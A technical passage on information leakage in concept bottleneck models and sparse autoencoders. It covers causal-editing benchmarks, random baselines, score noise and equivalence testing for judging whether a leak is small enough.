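In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) also found leakage even when concepts were predicted accurately. They measured leakage by how much better the label could be predicted from the predicted concepts than from the true ones, starting with the concepts least related to the label. On Shapes3D, a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.99 for concept prediction and 0.99 on DCI-D, but its leakage score was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

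Parisini and colleagues identify several causes of leakage, including weak training on the concepts and codes that can hold much more information than a yes-or-no concept needs. A final step that is too simple for the task also contributes to leakage, because the network then performs part of the task inside the concept codes. Incomplete concept lists had the most consistent effect in their tests, increasing leakage in 14 of 15 groups of models.

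They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of those concepts. The model might store clues about the spread in its code for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would also erase or alter those clues, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to tumour grade.

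They advise training a classifier on the true concepts first. If even a flexible classifier does poorly, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. If no more labels are available, they conclude that the task is not suited to a concept-based model. They also concede that models with graded concept scores often can't avoid leakage entirely, and that this may be acceptable in some uses.

### The case for allowing some

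Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that concept lists are normally incomplete, so banning leakage would make many of these models too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out about the label, and if the information about each concept stays in a known part of the code, so that correcting a concept changes only that part.

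The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species. Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of the 112 labelled concepts, then compared a model with very little leakage to a "hybrid" model with 500 extra units that had no assigned meaning. The hybrid's training included an extra term that penalized wrong labels after every concept had been set to its true value.

| | Low-leakage model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
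| Correct species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept prediction (1 is perfect) | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The hybrid also improved when the researcher corrected its concepts. Without the extra term, it didn't improve, and neither did several other leaky models. When the list of concepts was complete, all the leaky models improved with corrections, though some only slightly. Leakage therefore doesn't always prevent useful corrections, but it can when the list is incomplete and training does nothing to stop the leakage.

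Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which units mattered most for each species. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's five largest weights belonged to the same concepts as in the low-leakage model, compared with 4.45 for two low-leakage models with different seeds. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this strong evidence that hybrid and low-leakage models use concepts similarly.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 500 extra units can matter together even if each has a small weight. The hybrid's species accuracy was 26 percentage points higher than the low-leakage model's, and most of that gain must come from information outside the 22 concepts. A user who read only the top five would miss that information.

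The two papers also disagree about what a successful correction proves. Parisini and colleagues argued in 2025 that a bad response to corrections proves leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out. Their example is a type of model that learns two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". In two of five datasets, they found models that stored more information about the label in the vector that matched the concept's true value. Correcting the concept then improves the answer partly because it selects the vector with more label information, regardless of what the concept means. The hybrid model has no such pairs, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly.

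Another objection to leakage is that users can no longer reconstruct a model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that no model can fully explain its predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete. But if a model passes only yes-or-no concepts to its final step, those concepts fully explain its predictions, including wrong ones, even though an incomplete list can't explain the correct answers. The paper does not try to disprove that leakage also helps models exploit accidental patterns in the training data.

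The dispute is partly about what "leakage" means. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the information in the hybrid's 500 extra units as leakage, but those units are not assigned to any concept, so it is not leakage in the sense used so far. Parisini and colleagues accept that such units can in principle keep the concept codes interpretable, but warn that a model may rely on them so much that it bypasses the concepts.

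*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in between. It blocks any connection between concepts and labels that the designer hasn't allowed, adds a separate channel for information the concepts leave out, and penalises the model for relying on that channel. For the cancer model, a separate channel would be much safer than a clue hidden in the tumour grade. A doctor could correct the grade without changing the clue, and a developer could switch the channel off to see how much the recommendation depends on it.

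### Reading and steering language models

Researchers must find the codes in a language model before they can test them for leaks. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations to benchmark causal leakage. The facts about each city are its country, language, continent, latitude, longitude and time zone.

To test a feature thought to represent a city's continent, the researcher does the following.

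1. Give the model a text about Tokyo and record the feature's value.
2. Give it the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the feature's value with the one from Tokyo.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia".
4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", and check that the answer is still "French".

The cause score is the share of tests in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

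A feature that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. Replacing the whole representation of Paris with that of Tokyo would give roughly the reverse. Both cases average about 0.5, so an average of 0.5 is no evidence of success. The isolation score can also be high when a feature fails completely on one attribute. A city has five attributes besides the target, so a feature that always changes the language but never the other four still has an isolation score of 0.8.

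The isolation test tolerates some leakage because it counts only changes in the model's answer. A leak that lowers the probability of "French" from 95 to 60 per cent would not count, because "French" would still be the top answer. Huang and colleagues add that a model may not store two attributes separately, in which case no method could score perfectly. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so isolating the country would mean getting the model to place Paris in Japan while still placing it in Europe.

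With an SAE, the researcher also has to put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, so reconstruction error can change the answer too. In tests on the language model Llama 2 7B, the most successful method was one that Huang and colleagues trained directly to change one attribute and preserve the others.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether codes that seem to have little leakage between concepts when read also have little when changed. They generated about 380,000 sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science), and could vary how strongly pairs of these concepts were correlated. They then trained several kinds of SAE, along with supervised probes, on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

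By the usual scores, the SAEs separated the concepts well. Most codes predicted only one concept, and simple classifiers could predict all four concepts from the codes almost perfectly. But each concept was spread over many codes, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. The probes identified concepts better than the SAEs did, and their scores stayed stable until the correlation between two concepts in the training data rose above 0.5.

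The researchers then steered the models by changing the top code for each concept, and this often affected several concepts at once. The codes had almost no interaction, meaning that changing two together had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. Codes that don't interact can still affect more than one concept, as the rotated disc shows. Changing either of its codes alters both position and brightness, yet the effects of changing both codes add up.

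Steering with a code can change a second concept even if the code represents only the first. News stories often use the past tense, so a model steered towards news might reasonably use it more. To allow for this, researchers could rewrite the input as a news story, measure how much the tense changes, and count as leakage only the amount by which steering changes it further.

### Tolerances for four uses

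Leakage does the least harm when the goal is to describe what a code usually responds to. In the sparse example above, half of the code's variance was leakage, but the label "detects z₁" was correct for 95 per cent of strong firings. The label is still an incomplete account of the code, and it wouldn't reveal cases where z₁ is present but the code doesn't fire, as can happen with feature absorption.

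For prediction, the amount of leakage that can be tolerated depends on how much the new data differ from the old. Suppose someone uses the code z₁ + 0.1z₂ to estimate z₁, and the factors are independent with variance 1. The leak then adds an error with 1 per cent of z₁'s variance. If z₂'s standard deviation is ten times larger in the new data, the error's variance equals that of z₁. A leak can also improve predictions, as the extra information did in the bird models, as long as the pattern behind it still holds.

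Steering tolerates less leakage, because side effects grow with the size of the change and can spread over many factors. Suppose that raising a code by 1 raises its own factor by 1 and shifts each of 100 others by 0.1. If the factors count equally and are at right angles, the total unwanted shift is √100 × 0.1 = 1, as large as the intended one. Some side effects also matter more than others. A small change in a model's tendency to help with a dangerous request may be unacceptable even if the same change in its use of the past tense is acceptable. Researchers who have measured a side effect can sometimes cancel it. With the nearly clean disc, raising the position code by 0.1 whenever the brightness code goes up by 1 keeps the disc in place.

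A claim that information is absent holds only if there is almost no leakage. Suppose a company says that a representation no longer contains a person's sex, and tests 100 codes one at a time. Each code equals its own independent factor plus 0.1 times the supposedly missing factor, and every factor has variance 1. The missing factor explains only 1 per cent of the variance of any single code. But averaging the codes cancels much of the unrelated variation, and the average explains half of the variance of the missing factor. With 1,000 such codes it would explain 91 per cent. To support a claim of absence, a test therefore has to use all the codes together rather than separately, with predictors at least as capable as those that someone trying to recover the information might use.

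## What comparisons can support a claim when the true factors are unknown?

When the true factors are unknown, language model researchers rely on proxy metrics for how well a method recovers them. Suppose someone reports that single codes of an SAE predict concepts with an accuracy of 0.72. To interpret that score, we need to know what a meaningless method would score (the floor) and how much the score varies when nothing important has changed (the noise). It also helps to know what a perfect method would score (the ceiling). If a meaningless method scores 0.69 and repeated measurements differ by 0.03, a score of 0.72 is very little evidence that the SAE has recovered the true factors.

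### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Besides the synthetic test described earlier, Korznikov and colleagues ran a baseline comparison on real models. They trained SAEs with 73,728 codes on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and used SAEs with one random part as the baseline.

- *Frozen decoder.* Each code's direction is random and stays fixed. The encoder still learns when each code should fire.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
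- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder weights are random and fixed, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They used four metrics: explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Interpretability measures how well an automatic description of each code predicts which of 100 texts activate it. Half of the texts do, so guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing picks the code that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that code alone. The causal editing score is the overall RAVEL score described earlier.

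The best baseline on each metric scored close to the trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

But the best baseline was not the same one each time. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active codes.

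| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, random directions matched to the data's covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
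| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on sparse probing but not on causal editing, where a feature that does nothing scores about 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, using two SAE designs for each. The fully frozen baselines were significantly worse than the trained SAEs at causal editing in 20 of 24 comparisons, while the soft-frozen baseline was never significantly worse. However, these two additional settings are weak tests of causal editing because the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely above the score for a feature that does nothing.

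### Is the soft-frozen baseline random?

If a code's direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, it can turn by up to 37 degrees, and training can determine up to 36 per cent of its squared length. The code can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction. With 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Turning that direction towards the feature could raise the cosine to about 0.67, just below the 0.7 that many seed studies count as a match.

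Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is practically zero. This shows that no soft-frozen code can point exactly along the feature, but the codes may still have learned something about it. In the table, causal editing improves from 0.56 to 0.68 when the directions can turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95). Something the decoder learned therefore closes most of the gap between the frozen and trained SAEs.

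The soft-frozen SAE was chosen as a baseline because the directions of ordinary SAEs also seemed to move little during training. After 5 per cent of training, one ordinary SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions were still near their starting points. If that pattern lasts until the end of training, the soft-frozen SAE is close to an ordinary SAE, which makes it a poor example of a meaningless method.

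A high causal editing score does not prove that a code's direction is the network's own direction for a concept. At the limit of 0.8, the soft-frozen SAE edits facts as well as a fully trained one, even though at least 64 per cent of each direction's squared length comes from its random start. The SAE may score well partly because the test learns which codes to swap and can therefore combine many imperfect directions.

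### Which part of the SAE a metric measures

All of these baselines keep one half of the SAE trained, either the encoder or the decoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested two kinds of more severely damaged SAEs in an audit of SAEBench, the standard collection of proxy metrics for SAEs. One had a trained encoder but a shuffled decoder, so each code was paired with another code's direction. The other had random weights and a firing threshold set to give the usual number of active codes.

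| Metric | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five codes | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the sparse probing or interpretability scores, because both metrics depend only on when codes fire. A model with a frozen, random decoder scores well on them partly because its encoder is still trained and neither metric uses the decoder. A good interpretability score can support a claim about when a code fires, but not about what adding its direction to the network would do.

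The random SAE scores lower than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, and clearly lower than the trained SAE. But it still scores 0.744 on sparse probing, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because some of its thousands of random codes will separate two groups of texts by luck.

The right baseline depends on the claim. A claim that an SAE has learned good directions can be tested by comparing it with an SAE whose decoder is frozen. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied SAEs to numerical summaries of places on the Earth's surface. With 16 active codes, a frozen decoder left 22 per cent of the variance unexplained on one dataset and 47 per cent on another. Training the directions reduced these figures to 2.7 and 8.4 per cent. For a claim that two runs agree, the baseline is the agreement between random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse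 Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that when SAEs had little training, the similarity between runs could be within 1.5 per cent of that baseline, even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Another control keeps the SAE but removes what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the normal models with models at the very start of training, and with models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, so that the same word produced a different input each time.

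In the largest model, automatic explanations predicted the codes' activity about equally well whether the network was trained or random. Only the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

The codes themselves were different. In one random network, a code fired on "Stark" in the place name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the character Tony Stark. A random network doesn't erase the identity of its input words, so an SAE can find easily explained codes for particular words. These codes reflect real properties of the text, but not anything the network learned to compute.

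Heap and colleagues could detect this difference by measuring how widely each code's activity was spread over different tokens (words or pieces of words). If p_t is the share of a code's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t.

Entropy is 0 bits for a code that fires on only one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, the average entropy rose in later layers, while in random networks it stayed low. High entropy alone proves little, since the noise control also had it. But only the trained networks had codes that fired on many tokens and were still easy to explain.

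A random network is a useful baseline for testing the claim that a code reflects something the network learned. If the average interpretability score is no higher for a trained network than for a random one, the average can't support that claim, though individual codes still might. Heap and colleagues stress that they are criticizing the averages and do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

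### The smallest difference worth believing

Once a method scores above the floor, the next step is to check that the gap is larger than the noise. Chanin measured the noise by scoring the same SAE five times, with a different random seed for the evaluation each time. The seed affects choices such as the sample of texts, so any difference between the scores was noise.

The spurious correlation removal (SCR) metric starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man. It deletes the N codes most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The targeted probe perturbation (TPP) metric trains classifiers for several related classes, such as professions. It deletes the N codes that most affect one classifier and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy falls than the others'.

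| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, five codes | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 codes deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one code | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 codes deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies when someone scores two SAEs once each. If a single score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence is 2.78 (from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom) instead of the usual 1.96:

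smallest reliable gap = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

For TPP, s is 0.021, which gives about 0.083, almost as large as the average score. If one SAE scored 0.09 and another 0.16, we couldn't say which was better.

Averaging several runs of each SAE reduces the threshold. Chanin's formula for S runs is t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The paper gives this as roughly 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but the formula yields about 2.3s and 1.5s. Using the printed figures would therefore mean trusting some gaps that are too small. For TPP, the formula's thresholds are about 0.048 and 0.031.

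These thresholds cover only scoring noise. A claim that one SAE design is better than another must also allow for differences between training runs. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested how well 15 SAEs could control such a model. All of them beat a random direction, which scored 13.4 per cent, but changing only the training seed moved the score by up to 18.4 percentage points. Only two of the 15 beat a much simpler method using the difference between average activations in two conditions.

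### Do better SAEs get better scores?

A metric can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and compared each SAE's scores on the proxy metrics with how well it recovered those features. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the proxy ranked the SAEs in the same order as their feature recovery.

Sparse probing tracked the true MCC fairly well for features the SAEs had room to learn, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87. With 16 codes, however, almost all the SAEs detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Scores that close to the maximum can't show which SAE is better.

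The correlation between SAE quality and score was about zero for TPP with ten codes deleted. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten codes deleted but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse when 500 were deleted.

Chanin also scored a perfect oracle, an artificial SAE whose 4,096 codes exactly matched the directions and strengths of 4,096 true features. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with ten codes deleted. A likely reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one code for a single unwanted feature, so deleting ten also removes nine other features. An SAE that spread the unwanted feature over ten codes would not have this problem. Trying to maximize this score could therefore make an SAE worse.

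A comparison with a floor would not have revealed this failure. On a real model, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero when Chanin shuffled the decoder or randomized the SAE. A metric can reliably separate broken SAEs from working ones and still rank the working ones badly. Interpretability and RAVEL couldn't be tested against a ceiling because they need real text or a real language model, and SynthSAEBench has neither.

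In the audit's remaining test, Chanin followed SAEs through training to see whether the metrics could tell them apart. With 500 codes deleted, SCR and TPP fell as training went on. Chanin then trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each and split the variation in each score into differences between the four versions, differences between seeds, and changes during training. The version accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variation in only 7 of 34 scores. For one-code sparse probing, it accounted for 5 per cent and the seed for 71 per cent.

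For nine of the scores, a different version ranked first under each of the three seeds. Chanin points out that this would happen about 38 per cent of the time if the winners were random, so the split of the variation is better evidence. It comes from one layer of one language model, but it suggests that most of these metrics can't guide small design choices without many training runs.

### Showing that a leak is small enough

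Claims about leakage often require showing that an effect is too small to matter, whereas the comparisons so far aim to show that a difference is real. Researchers sometimes test for a leak, find no statistically significant effect and conclude that there is no leak. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, explain that this is a mistake because a small study can miss a real effect.

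Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides on a margin Δ, the largest effect that would not matter. If δ is the true effect, the hypothesis to reject is that the effect is at least as large as the margin:

H₀: |δ| ≥ Δ, against H₁: |δ| < Δ.

The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, each at the 5 per cent level. The null hypothesis is δ ≤ −Δ in one and δ ≥ Δ in the other. The researcher can claim equivalence only if both are rejected, which is the same as the 90 per cent confidence interval lying entirely between −Δ and Δ. *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that the two tests need no correction, because δ can't be both below −Δ and above Δ.

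Suppose a developer wants to make a language model more polite by raising a "politeness" code, without changing how often it refuses harmless requests. The developer decides beforehand to accept a change of up to 2 percentage points in this refusal rate, in either direction. The table shows four possible results. All the numbers are invented.

| Change in refusals (points) | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Conclusion |
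|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 2.0 | −1.8 to 4.8 | no | inconclusive |
| +0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.1 | no | any leak is small enough |
| +0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 1.3 | yes | a leak, but small enough |
| +3.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 to 4.5 | yes | the leak is too large |

The top two results are both "not significant", but only one supports the developer's claim. The other has a standard error of 2.0, so the data rule out a fall of 2 points but not a rise of 2 or even 4 points. In the third row, an ordinary test detects a leak, but the developer can still use the code because the leak is within the margin.

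Equivalence tests can need a lot of data. If the model normally refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests and the code has no effect on refusals, the developer would need about 2,000 requests with steering and 2,000 without it for an 80 per cent chance of passing the test.

The same reasoning applies to the claim that frozen baselines match trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues found no significant difference in sparse probing between the trained SAE (0.721) and the frozen decoder with data-matched directions (0.692), but each figure is an average over only three seeds. The published standard deviations give a 90 per cent interval of about −0.01 to 0.07 for the trained SAE's advantage. The frozen decoder may be just as good, or its advantage over guessing may be almost a third smaller than the trained SAE's. Three seeds are too few to show that the two are equivalent within, say, 0.03.

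### Choosing the margin

The conclusion depends heavily on the margin Δ. If the developer had allowed a change of 5 points, all four results in the table would have passed, so researchers normally have to fix the margin before seeing the data. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) adds that the margin is hard to justify even when it is chosen in advance, and that the people affected often disagree about it.

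If nobody set a margin in advance, a researcher can still report which effects the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, estimates one effect at −0.088 standard deviations and reports that the data exclude effects of 0.174 or more. It does not call the effect negligible, because nobody had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.174 would be negligible. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests that allow for a margin chosen after seeing the data. Such tests can control the error rate, but they don't measure how many extra refusals users will tolerate.

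Synthetic data can help set a margin for leakage, because researchers can add leaks of known size and see when they start to do harm. In the earlier example of a code with leaks of 0.1 from each of 100 sparse factors, about 95 per cent of the detector's firings are correct. This falls to about 75 per cent with leaks of 0.12 and about 11 per cent with leaks of 0.2. If a user needs at least 90 per cent of firings to be correct, the margin is 0.1 per factor.

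But this margin depends on how the synthetic data were made. If every factor were on for 1 input in 50 instead of 1 in 100, only about 57 per cent of firings would be correct with the same leaks of 0.1. As with SynthSAEBench, nobody knows which settings match a real language model. Trying several plausible generators and keeping the strictest margin would help, but only if one of the generators resembles the real model.

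A leak of 0.1 is defined in terms of true factors, so for a real network researchers would have to convert it into a proxy metric. That conversion may change from one dataset to another. When Chanin altered the feature statistics in SynthSAEBench, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants, although each variant had only five trained SAEs.

It is therefore safer to define the margin by something measurable in the real model, as the developer did with refusals. Planting leaks just above the margin in synthetic data can then show how often the test wrongly passes them. The test still covers only the side effects that someone thought to measure, so a politeness code that passes the refusal test could still make the model's answers less accurate.
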